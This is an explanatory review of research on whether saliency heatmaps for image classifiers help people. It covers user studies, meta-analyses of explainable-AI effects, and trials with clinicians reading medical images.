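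Scoring a heatmap with a formula takes less effort than testing it on people. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such automatic metrics with the ratings and performance of 166 people, nearly all graduates in information or communication technology. Each person saw heatmaps from only one method, either Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. In each of 12 rounds, they looked at three photographs of one kind of object, such as an ostrich, with their heatmaps. They then estimated how often the classifier recognised that object and judged which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

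| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error when estimating the classifier's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Automatic metrics on which the method did best | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The three groups gave similar ratings of trust and satisfaction. The Grad-CAM group estimated accuracy significantly better than the other two groups, and judged single photographs better than the LIME group. Yet guided backpropagation did best on most of the automatic metrics, including two of the three meant to measure faithfulness. Its images hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers.

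For some metrics, better scores even went with worse estimates. One of them penalises maps that change a lot when the image changes slightly, but with both Grad-CAM and LIME, people made better estimates for the objects whose maps were less stable. There were only 12 kinds of object, so this may just reflect which ones happened to be easy. Grad-CAM was somewhat more useful than its rivals, but the experiment had no group without maps, so an error of 18 points might be no better than people would manage with the photographs alone.

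Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried replacing human participants with 14 multimodal language models, which can process images as well as text. They gave the models adapted versions of five earlier studies and checked whether the models' responses ranked the explanations in the same order as people's had. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The highest was 0.88, for GPT-5 mini, and the lowest was 0.31, for Gemma 3 27B.

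The details are less promising than these averages. In one of the five studies, people were most accurate when AI advice came with similar cases, less accurate without any AI, and least accurate when the advice came with scores for each feature. Nine of the 14 models had a correlation of exactly 0.5 with this order, which, with three conditions, means they swapped two neighbouring conditions. Since "no AI" was in the middle, each of these models was wrong about whether one kind of explained advice was better or worse than no AI.

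Kenny and colleagues' own analysis helps to explain this. Let $m_i$ be people's average result with explanation $i$, and $e_i$ the amount by which a model's average differs from it. The model is certain to put explanations $i$ and $j$ in the right order if

$$|e_i - e_j| < |m_i - m_j|$$

A model can therefore get the results wrong and still rank the explanations correctly, as long as it is off by a similar amount each time. But when two explanations have nearly the same effect on people, a small difference in the model's errors can reverse their order, so the models are least reliable for comparing explanations of similar value. None of the five studies tested image heatmaps. Kenny and colleagues recommend using the method to supplement studies with people, for example to choose which explanations to test.

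### Counting studies

Müller's review covers the largest set of experiments on heatmaps. Of its 68 studies, 47 compared heatmaps with no explanation. Some benefit appeared in 55.3% of the 47, some null effect (no detectable difference) in 70.2%, and some negative effect in 29.8%.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can count in several categories. For example, if heatmaps make people slower but no more accurate, the study counts as both a negative effect and a null effect. A study also counts in two categories if heatmaps help with one set of images but not with another. A study that tests many conditions has more chances to fall into each category.

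The percentages also don't show how large the effects were. A study with a large overall benefit and a small harm in one condition counts once as a benefit and once as a harm. Müller also set no minimum standard for sample size or statistics, and only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. Some of the benefits may be due to chance, and some of the null effects may come from samples too small to detect a difference. The counts are still enough to show that heatmaps don't reliably help. Müller found benefits mainly in AI-focused tasks.

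### Pooling effect sizes

A meta-analysis estimates the size of an effect by combining the results of many experiments. Because tasks differ in difficulty, researchers first convert each result to a common scale, the standardised mean difference (SMD):

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{mean with explanations} - \text{mean in the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how much individuals' results vary. By convention, an SMD of about 0.2 is small and one of about 0.5 is medium.

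*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled the results of nine articles. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) pooled 14, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27. The table gives their estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

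| Year | Articles | Explained AI advice against no AI | Explained AI advice against AI advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The 2026 analysis compared explained AI advice with no AI (4,589 participants) and with AI advice alone (7,706 participants). Both estimates barely changed as the evidence grew, and the second became more precise. Explained AI advice helps people moderately, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the advice rather than the explanations.

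Converting the SMDs back into accuracy makes it easier to see how little the explanations add. In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was about 11 percentage points, so an SMD of 0.52 is a gain of almost six points and an SMD of 0.09 is a gain of about one point. The example of the 100 questions had the same one-point gain, but overreliance rose by 15 points. The meta-analyses measured only accuracy, so they cannot show whether overreliance also rose in the real experiments.

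Even one point may be an overestimate. In the 2026 analysis, Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Typical problems were removing participants after assigning them to groups and leaving out information about how they were assigned. Compared with AI advice alone, explanations had an SMD of 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The 2024 analysis had already found an SMD of 0.38 in high-risk studies. The comparison with no AI showed no such pattern, so the benefit of AI advice itself appears reliable.

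Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74, compared with AI advice alone, so an average near zero could conceal large benefits in some settings and large harms in others. Haag also concludes that the effect depends strongly on the circumstances. But in Haag's 2026 analysis, five of the 68 comparisons accounted for most of the variation. Without them, the average was 0.10 and the remaining differences between studies were mostly what chance would produce. Most of the experiments seem to have found much the same small effect, which makes it less likely that explanations already work very well in many settings.

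These figures are only indirect evidence about heatmaps, because the meta-analyses combine studies of text, tables and images. In the 2022 analysis, only two of the nine articles used images, and neither tested heatmaps. One was Buçinca and colleagues' study of meals, and in the other, people saw how certain the AI was about a dog's breed. Haag's 2026 estimates were 0.11 for feature attribution, the category that includes heatmaps, 0.07 for example-based explanations, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, which show how the input would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. The differences between the three types were not statistically significant.

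Haag also excluded studies in which people predicted the AI's answers, so the result provides little evidence about developers looking for faults in a model. The definition of an explanation also differs between the analyses. Schemmer and colleagues included confidence scores as explanations, while Haag counted a prediction with a confidence score as AI advice alone.

### Whether people can learn from explanations

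Most participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was likely to be wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this makes the results look too pessimistic. They re-analysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition.

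Berger and colleagues measured complementarity by comparing each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. This is a harder test than Haag's comparison with people who had AI advice but no explanation. When people had explanations without feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two, with an effect size of −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both explanations and feedback, the effect size was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

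The negative figure does not mean that the explanations did harm, because the comparison was not with people who had AI advice without explanations. If an AI is much more accurate than a person, involving the person will often worsen performance, with or without an explanation.

Feedback might make explanations more useful because a person who learns the right answer after each case can discover, for instance, that the AI tends to be wrong when the heatmap highlights the edge of an X-ray. Without feedback, they have to guess what such a heatmap means.

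The evidence for this is still thin. The positive estimate rests on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for other study characteristics one at a time. But Alufaisan and colleagues gave participants ten practice cases and told them after every decision whether they had been right, and the explanations still made no significant difference.

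Feedback in an experiment is also immediate and accurate. Berger and colleagues note that people learn much less when feedback is delayed or unreliable. A radiologist may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, or may never find out, and so may have little chance to learn which heatmaps to distrust.

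## On which tasks do heatmaps help?

Heatmaps have helped most in AI-focused tasks, such as predicting a network's answers, but even there the benefit depends on what people have to work out.

### Predicting what a network will answer

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to predict its answer for a new image. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, 64 people with a technical background tried to do this with a network that detects objects in photographs. They predicted whether the network would report a cat in each of seven new photographs and a horse in each of seven others. With each photograph, they saw 12 similar ones and the network's results for them: six correct detections, three missed animals and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of these 12 examples, but nobody saw a heatmap of the new photograph.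 The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels.

People with heatmaps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). Participants overestimated the network, expecting it to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in only 42.9%. Overall, they correctly predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. People with heatmaps did better on false alarms (49.2%) and misses (43.8%), though still worse than chance. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the network's errors, but this is only suggestive because the researchers did not design the study to compare these cases.

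The heatmaps had a much bigger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network responded to. Features that a heatmap can mark, such as legs or ears, made up 83.9% of those listed by the heatmap group and 54.6% of those listed by the other group.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to predict a network's answers in three settings, with about 240 workers in each.

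- **Huskies and wolves.** The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, so people had to discover a bias.
- **Leaves.** The network told apart two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes, so people had to learn a strategy that they didn't know themselves.
- **Foxes.** The network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, so people had to understand its errors.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them while predicting. One group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the network, in case any coloured picture made people pay more attention. For the animals, half of the network's answers were wrong, so participants couldn't succeed just by naming the animal. The table shows the average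 accuracy over the three rounds for five of the eight groups in each setting.

| What people saw while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

Grad-CAM added 21 percentage points for huskies and wolves, one of the largest benefits in this literature. For leaves, its seven-point gain was not statistically significant, but the gains from SmoothGrad, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may have blurred fine details such as leaf veins and edges. None of the six methods tested helped significantly with foxes.

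Colin and colleagues think the foxes were difficult because a heatmap that marks the ears of both species does not show which feature of the ears matters. They measured how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked, and heatmaps were less useful when these parts were more alike. Faithfulness did not explain the results, because in the two settings where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods scored best on a common faithfulness metric. The three settings also differed in other ways, including the network, so similarity is a plausible but unproven explanation.

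### Predicting the effect of a change to the image

A heatmap should also help people predict what happens when part of an image disappears, but a single map may leave out other regions that would have been enough for the network to recognise the object. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) describe a goldfinch that a network confidently recognises from any one of three small regions. They divided each of 50,000 photographs into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of the network's confidence. For about 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough.

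They therefore designed a diagram that starts with several of these sufficient regions and shows how the network's confidence falls as patches are removed from each one. In a study, 100 people saw two versions of a photograph with different parts covered and predicted which one the network would score higher. Those with the diagram were right significantly more often than those with a single heatmap.

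*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested a similar task with blurred images. Its 42 participants, who had some experience with machine learning, predicted whether a network that detects trains and buses would change its answer when a large part of the image was blurry. They were right 56.9% of the time without heatmaps, 63.1% when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps only while learning, and 58.3% when they also saw them while answering. Neither difference from the result without heatmaps was significant.

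The heatmaps may even have distracted people from a simple rule. If the network had found no train or bus in the original image, blurring did not change its answer. Of the participants without heatmaps, 83.3% mentioned this rule when describing the network, compared with 12.5% of those with Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. One person in the Grad-CAM group thought the network looked for streaks of similar colour. Each group had only about six people, so the percentages are rough.

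### Rejecting faulty models

Participants in Colin and colleagues' study recognised that a network relied on snow, but a developer also has to decide whether such a network is fit for use. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs with a classifier's answers and heatmaps, then rated how likely they were to recommend selling the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for a sound classifier and two of the faulty ones.

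| Classifier | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Learned from wrongly labelled images | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the classifier that had learned from wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its answers were wrong. The heatmaps would probably not have exposed this fault, because in a separate test without participants, maps from networks trained with the right and wrong label for the same image looked very similar.

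The heatmaps did reveal the problem with the classifier that relied on the background. Most testers said that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. Some recommended the classifier anyway, and with Integrated Gradients its median rating was no lower than the sound classifier's. Noticing an odd heatmap was apparently not enough to convince people that the classifier was unfit for sale. All the groups in this comparison had heatmaps, so it cannot show how many people would have rejected the classifier without them.

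Snow and bamboo forests are also easy to recognise in a heatmap, but other faults may be hard to see, and a developer may not know what kind to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on accidental signals in the training images. They found that heatmaps and two other types of explanation were ineffective at revealing a signal the user did not know about in advance, especially one that was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes made a network appear to rely on a signal when it did not, which could lead a developer to try to repair a sound model.

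### Choosing between two models

Im and colleagues also asked their participants to choose between two networks. One had learned to detect trains and buses. The other had learned from images in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled "train or bus", so it detected those vehicles instead. After studying 32 examples, participants judged which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images, and which one a company should use at a station.

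Some participants saw ideal heatmaps that the researchers had made up. If a network reported a train or bus, its heatmap highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular area if the image contained no vehicle. Otherwise, it highlighted some other object. The difference between the two networks' heatmaps always indicated the right answer, so real heatmaps could hardly be more informative.

| Heatmap | Seen only while learning | Also seen while answering |
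|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Ideal | 72.2% | 75.6% |

Participants without heatmaps were right 67.8% of the time, and none of the differences from this figure was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with about six people per group, the study was too small to show that no heatmap can help people choose a model. The ideal heatmap's advantage of almost eight points would be valuable if it were real.

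People's descriptions of the networks are more informative. Among those with the ideal heatmap, 41.7% mentioned that one network mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with 16.7% of those without a heatmap. Other participants drew different conclusions from the same simple highlighting, including one who thought the faulty network was looking for "any coherent object". Even a perfect heatmap needs interpretation, and not everyone learned how to read it from 32 examples.

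### How developers use heatmaps

Professional developers have more time and knowledge than the people in most of these experiments. Müller discusses a study by Balayn and colleagues (2022), in which developers looked for faults in image classifiers and explained how they worked. Heatmaps helped them form and test ideas about which features a network used. They could also find faults behind correct answers, for example when a network recognised an object from something beside it. People with AI expertise relied on heatmaps more than less experienced participants did.

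But the developers were prone to confirmation bias. Once they had found an apparent problem in a few images, they tended to stop searching, though the network might have had other faults. People also tended to assume that the highlighted features were relevant if the network had classified the image correctly and irrelevant if it hadn't. This assumption can hide a fault, because a network can classify an image correctly by relying on irrelevant features.

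Developers also can't tell from a few heatmaps how common a problem is. According to Müller, a 2023 study by Sun and colleagues found that developers could be unsure whether a fault affected the whole dataset, or what to do about it if it did. Both studies tested tools that combined heatmaps with summaries of the network's behaviour across many images. Developers used the summaries to understand the correct predictions, which were the majority, and found heatmaps most useful for understanding the errors.

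### Judging images with the AI's help

When the task is about the image itself, the results are mostly worse. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 laypeople whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Half judged everyday objects and half judged dog breeds. Everyone saw the network's label and confidence score, and most also saw one type of visual aid.

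Three of the four aids were heatmaps. One came from Grad-CAM and another from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small area that gives the highest score for the chosen class. The third came from a separate program that finds the main object in a picture without using any information about the classifier. The fourth aid showed the three most similar training images with the label that the network had chosen.

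| What people saw | Accuracy on everyday objects | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence score only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Plus Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Plus extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Plus map of the main object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Plus three similar images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

The similar images were significantly better than Grad-CAM for everyday objects. For dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with either extremal perturbation or the similar images than with the confidence score alone, while Grad-CAM made no significant difference.

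These averages come from an unusually difficult set of images. The network was right about only a third of them and wrong about another third. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the network fail. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also calculated what the results would be for unaltered photographs in their usual proportions. For everyday objects, people were right 84.79% of the time with the confidence score alone and up to 88.77% with heatmaps. Without people, a rule that accepted the network's label whenever its confidence was above a threshold was right 80.79% of the time.

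This result is an exception to the poor record of heatmaps in image-focused tasks, although Müller counts the study among those that found no benefit for simple images. People also did better with the map of the main object, which contains no information about the classifier, so at least some of the gain may have come from drawing attention to the object or from making people more cautious. Participants with this map rejected the network's labels more often than the others, which helps when a label is wrong.

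On unaltered photographs of dogs, the network alone was right 81.14% of the time. People who saw confidence scores or heatmaps did worse, and only those who saw similar images did better, at 82.88%. Most people can recognize a cauldron but can't tell many dog breeds apart, so they had less to contribute on this task.

Adversarial photographs of dogs were the hardest, and the confidence score alone worked best for them. Adding a heatmap or similar images tended to make people accept the wrong breed. The heatmap usually marked a large part of the dog's body rather than a feature that distinguished the breed, and the similar images often showed a breed that looked almost identical. Similar images were more useful when the classes looked different. For example, when the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, Grad-CAM just highlighted the bird, but the similar images let people see that real lorikeets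 had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the everyday-object test with 11 machine learning researchers. The five who saw Grad-CAM were right 68.00% of the time, and the six who saw similar images were right 76.67% of the time. This suggests that knowing how Grad-CAM works does not make it more helpful than similar images, but the groups were tiny and nobody took the test without a visual aid.

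In one of the 19 online studies in *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022), 50 people used Grad-CAM heatmaps to judge whether a network had correctly identified birds in photographs. They weren't shown the species names. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones, so the heatmaps barely helped them tell the two apart.

In another task, participants saw heatmaps for four possible species and had to choose the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network had classified the bird correctly and 26.4% when it had not. For everyday objects, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%. The heatmaps contained some information about the right answer, but very little when the network was wrong and people needed to correct it.

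When Kim and colleagues told participants what the everyday objects were, accuracy fell slightly, to 49.2% and 27.2%. The researchers suggest that participants may then have preferred heatmaps that neatly covered the named object, although neat coverage was a poor indicator of the right answer. The four options differed only in their heatmaps, so the study can't show whether heatmaps would help people who also see the class names.

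*Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic task using TraffickCam, a search engine that helps analysts fight human trafficking by identifying hotel rooms in photographs. TraffickCam returns a list of similar rooms, and the user decides which ones belong to the same hotel. Some participants could open a heatmap showing which parts of two photographs led the system to rate them as similar.

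The researchers recruited 54 people on a college campus and analysed the results of 45. Participants listed the hotels they considered possible and scored 1 if the correct one was first, 0.5 if second, and so on down to 0 if it was missing. They averaged 0.69 with heatmaps and 0.63 without them on the two hard searches, and nearly everyone was right on the two easy ones. Heatmaps had no significant effect on accuracy, confidence or time.

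Seven people, about a quarter of the heatmap group, never opened a heatmap, and the researchers left them out of the comparison. This makes the comparison less reliable, because the remaining users had chosen to look at the heatmaps and may have differed from the others in other ways. Participants who understood how image search works did better on the hard searches and opened about four heatmaps per session, compared with eight for those who understood it less well. Several of them used the heatmaps to check a match they had already found.

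### Teaching people to tell categories apart

Heatmaps have a better record as a teaching aid. Müller describes two studies, by Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) and by Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), that used heatmaps as feedback while training people to distinguish similar categories. For example, a learner who misnamed a butterfly might see the correct name and a heatmap marking a spot on its wing. In both studies, people who trained with heatmaps were more accurate in a later test.

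This use avoids some of the problems in the other image-focused tasks. The learner already has the correct answer when the heatmap appears, so the heatmap can't persuade them to accept a wrong one. They also see many examples, which gives them a chance to work out which feature the highlighted places share. In Colin and colleagues' experiment with leaves, people also studied heatmaps first and then had to work without them.

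Both teaching systems also used strategies to choose which images a learner saw, and they did better with these strategies than with ordinary heatmaps alone. A good choice of examples may therefore explain part of their success.

### Tasks that depend on where to look

Müller's explanation for the mixed results is that heatmaps help when the difficulty lies in knowing where to look. Noticing that a network relies on snow is such a task, since people only need to see that the highlighted area is not the animal. In a 2020 experiment by Chu and colleagues, heatmaps did not help people estimate age from faces. Participants presumably knew that wrinkles mattered but not how to translate them into an age. Distorted heatmaps also did no harm, as one would expect if people had little use for being shown where to look.

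Müller also found that the benefit depends on whether the AI is right. In AI-focused tasks, heatmaps mostly help when the AI is wrong. People tend to assume that an image they find easy is also easy for the AI, and a heatmap that highlights an unexpected part of the image can correct this assumption. In image-focused tasks, heatmaps help when the AI is right, because they then point to features that distinguish the classes. Kim and colleagues' results for birds fit this pattern.

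Some of the other results do not fit this pattern. The fox task was AI-focused and half of the network's answers were wrong, yet heatmaps did not help. Müller's point about location can explain this, since the maps for the two species marked similar-looking features. The leaf task is harder to classify. It was AI-focused in that people predicted the network's answers, but the heatmaps helped them understand a strategy that worked, and Müller cites the result as evidence about image-focused tasks. It may be more useful to ask whether people need to catch an error or learn a distinguishing feature than whether the question is about the AI or the image.

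An experiment by Shen and Huang (2020) is harder to reconcile with the theory. According to Müller, heatmaps made participants worse at understanding a network's errors, including those caused by features in the background. Heatmaps should help with such errors because they show which part of the image the network relied on. However, participants had to identify the wrong label the network had given, and knowing that it relied on the background may not be enough to guess the label.

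The hotel searches also seem to depend on knowing where to look in the image, because a distinctive lamp or headboard can identify the hotel. But the heatmap may not point to the right place, because it marks what the system found similar, which may not be what distinguishes one hotel from another. In one of Wazzan and colleagues' examples, it highlights the decorative cloths on two beds, but the cloths have different stripes, and the lamps outside the highlighted area also differ.

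Müller developed this explanation from the same studies it is meant to explain, and had to infer what each task demanded of people. It therefore needs testing in new experiments, ideally ones in which people search for a target and a comparison group sees the AI's answer without a heatmap. The closest evidence comes from older research on visual inspection, where correct highlights consistently helped people find targets. But when Müller and colleagues tested simulated heatmaps in a 2024 experiment on visual quality control, people did worse with misplaced highlights than with no explanation.

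## Do heatmaps help doctors diagnose?

Doctors can miss an abnormality on a scan by not looking in the right place. If Müller is right that heatmaps help when the difficulty is knowing where to look, they should be useful in radiology. Clinicians also know their images far better than the laypeople in most other experiments, so they should be better at noticing when a heatmap marks something irrelevant.

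*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of an AI's reading of medical images. Of these, 37 used attribution methods and 20 used Grad-CAM, the most common single method. The results seem encouraging. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured diagnostic decisions, the reviewers classify 23 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative. Results were positive in a larger share of the studies that measured whether clinicians found the explanations useful (20 of 22).

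The best studies are much less favourable. Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight as having a low risk of bias, and their summaries mention an effect on diagnosis for just three of these. The explanation itself did not improve diagnosis in any of the three. In one, Rezaeian and colleagues found that 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.

### Why the overall count is so favourable

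One reason is that Ud Din and colleagues accept either "no AI" or "AI without an explanation" as a baseline, so a study can count as positive because of the AI's answers alone. For example, they count as positive a study in which neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. But the neurosurgeons had already reached 87.7% before they saw a heatmap, and the remaining gain was not statistically significant, as the reviewers note elsewhere.

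Most of the studies were also small, with a median of ten participants and some with only one, so a single unusual doctor could determine the result. The total of 861 clinicians is too high because it includes 118 people from the largest study who were not medical experts. Ud Din and colleagues rate about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, but this largely reflects size, because they gave that rating to every study with fewer than ten clinicians. Still, Haag found a similar pattern in experiments from many fields, where explanations looked most useful in the studies with the highest risk of bias.

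Finally, many studies never observed clinicians making a diagnosis. In 21 of the 51, the researchers only surveyed clinicians about the explanations or had a few specialists check them by eye. Even some of the eight studies with a low risk of bias had this problem. One surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM as understandable and trustworthy, but it didn't measure whether they diagnosed better with it. Another tested how well 27 ophthalmologists understood six kinds of AI output, and found that they often understood less than they thought.

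### What a heatmap adds to the AI's answer

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few studies that measured the effect of the heatmap separately. The participants were 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in specialist training. Each read MRI scans of 25 patients with gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the highest grade, or a lower-grade glioma. The grade helps surgeons choose between removing the tumour aggressively, taking a biopsy, and waiting.

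The neurosurgeons answered three times for each patient: on their own, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing a heatmap. The AI was right about 22 of the 25 patients. The researchers had compared 16 attribution methods and chosen SmoothGrad because its maps were the most faithful to this classifier, so the heatmaps had a better chance of helping than in most studies.

The neurosurgeons' average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's answer (p = 0.002), and to 88.5% when they also saw the heatmap (p = 0.35). The second gain was not statistically significant and is about 0.11 standard deviations, close to the 0.09 that Haag found for explanations of all kinds. Even with heatmaps, the neurosurgeons were not significantly more accurate than the AI alone, so the study did not find complementarity.

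Jin and colleagues also published the number of decisions in which the neurosurgeon and the AI were right or wrong, which makes it possible to calculate reliance.

| | Neurosurgeon alone | With the AI's answer | With the answer and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeon right when the AI was right (670 decisions) | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| Neurosurgeon wrong when the AI was wrong (89 decisions) | 43.8% | 52.8% | 51.7% |

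Seeing the AI's answer helped neurosurgeons when it was right and led some to repeat its mistakes when it was wrong. The heatmap barely changed either effect. After seeing it, neurosurgeons changed 13 of their 759 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. A good explanation would be most useful when the doctor and the AI have made the same mistake, because nothing else would alert the doctor. This happened in 47 decisions, and neurosurgeons corrected only three after seeing the heatmap.

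The fixed order may have affected this result in either direction. Neurosurgeons saw the heatmap when they were considering the scan for the third time, which could have improved their answers even if the heatmap was useless. But they had already answered twice and may have been reluctant to change their answer. A big benefit from these heatmaps is unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a benefit of one percentage point because the researchers based the sample size on the much larger effect of the AI's answer.

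In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They worked without help, with the AI's grade, or with the grade and an Integrated Gradients heatmap. The table gives the results for moderate disease, as reported in Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms*. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases the doctors detected, and specificity is the share of cases without the disease they correctly cleared.

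| | Without help | With the AI's grade | With the grade and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Specificity | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. At these rates, the AI's grade would help doctors find about eight more of the 100 cases but cause four or five extra false alarms. Adding the heatmap would find about one more case and cause about five more false alarms. This is a much worse trade-off than using the grade alone, though a clinic might still accept it because an unnecessary referral does less harm than untreated eye disease. The differences between the last two columns are also small enough that they may be partly due to chance.

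According to Ophthalmology 360, the heatmap made doctors more accurate for patients with retinopathy and less accurate for those without it. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, instead attribute the loss of accuracy to the AI's assistance in general. Both accounts fit the table, where specificity falls slightly at each step. The heatmap may reduce accuracy for healthy eyes because it still highlights something, which a doctor may mistake for a lesion.

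The study also had more favourable results. Retina specialists were more accurate with the AI's assistance than either unassisted doctors or the AI alone, an example of complementarity. Assistance slowed the doctors at first, but they sped up with practice, most of all when they had heatmaps, perhaps because they were learning either to read the maps or to ignore them.

*Color Shadows 2* (Natali, Famiglini and colleagues, 2023), which tested heatmaps for detecting spinal fractures in X-rays, is harder to interpret. It reports that explained AI support had a "clear and positive impact" on diagnosis, but Ud Din and colleagues list it among the studies that found no improvement from adding heatmaps to the AI's predictions. Both could be true if the first compares explained advice with no AI and the second compares it with the AI's answer alone. The two papers also disagree about who took part,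 since Natali and colleagues refer to radiologists and the review refers to 16 orthopaedists. Until somebody resolves these contradictions, the study is poor evidence for either side.

### Gains without a prediction-only condition

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022) found that AI assistance helped radiologists interpret mammograms. BI-RADS 4 is the category for breast lesions suspicious enough to need a biopsy. Four radiologists judged whether 200 such lesions were benign or malignant, and the researchers checked their answers against the biopsy results. The study's heatmaps came from an occlusion method, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the AI's output changes.

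Unlike the neurosurgeons, these radiologists saw the heatmap before the AI's answer. Their average accuracy was 75.0% without help and 75.3% with the heatmap, not a significant difference. It rose to 77.8% when they also saw the AI's answer and how certain it was (p = 0.045). The AI's accuracy, calculated from its sensitivity and specificity, was about 73%. The radiologists with full assistance therefore did better than they or the AI did alone, which few studies have found.

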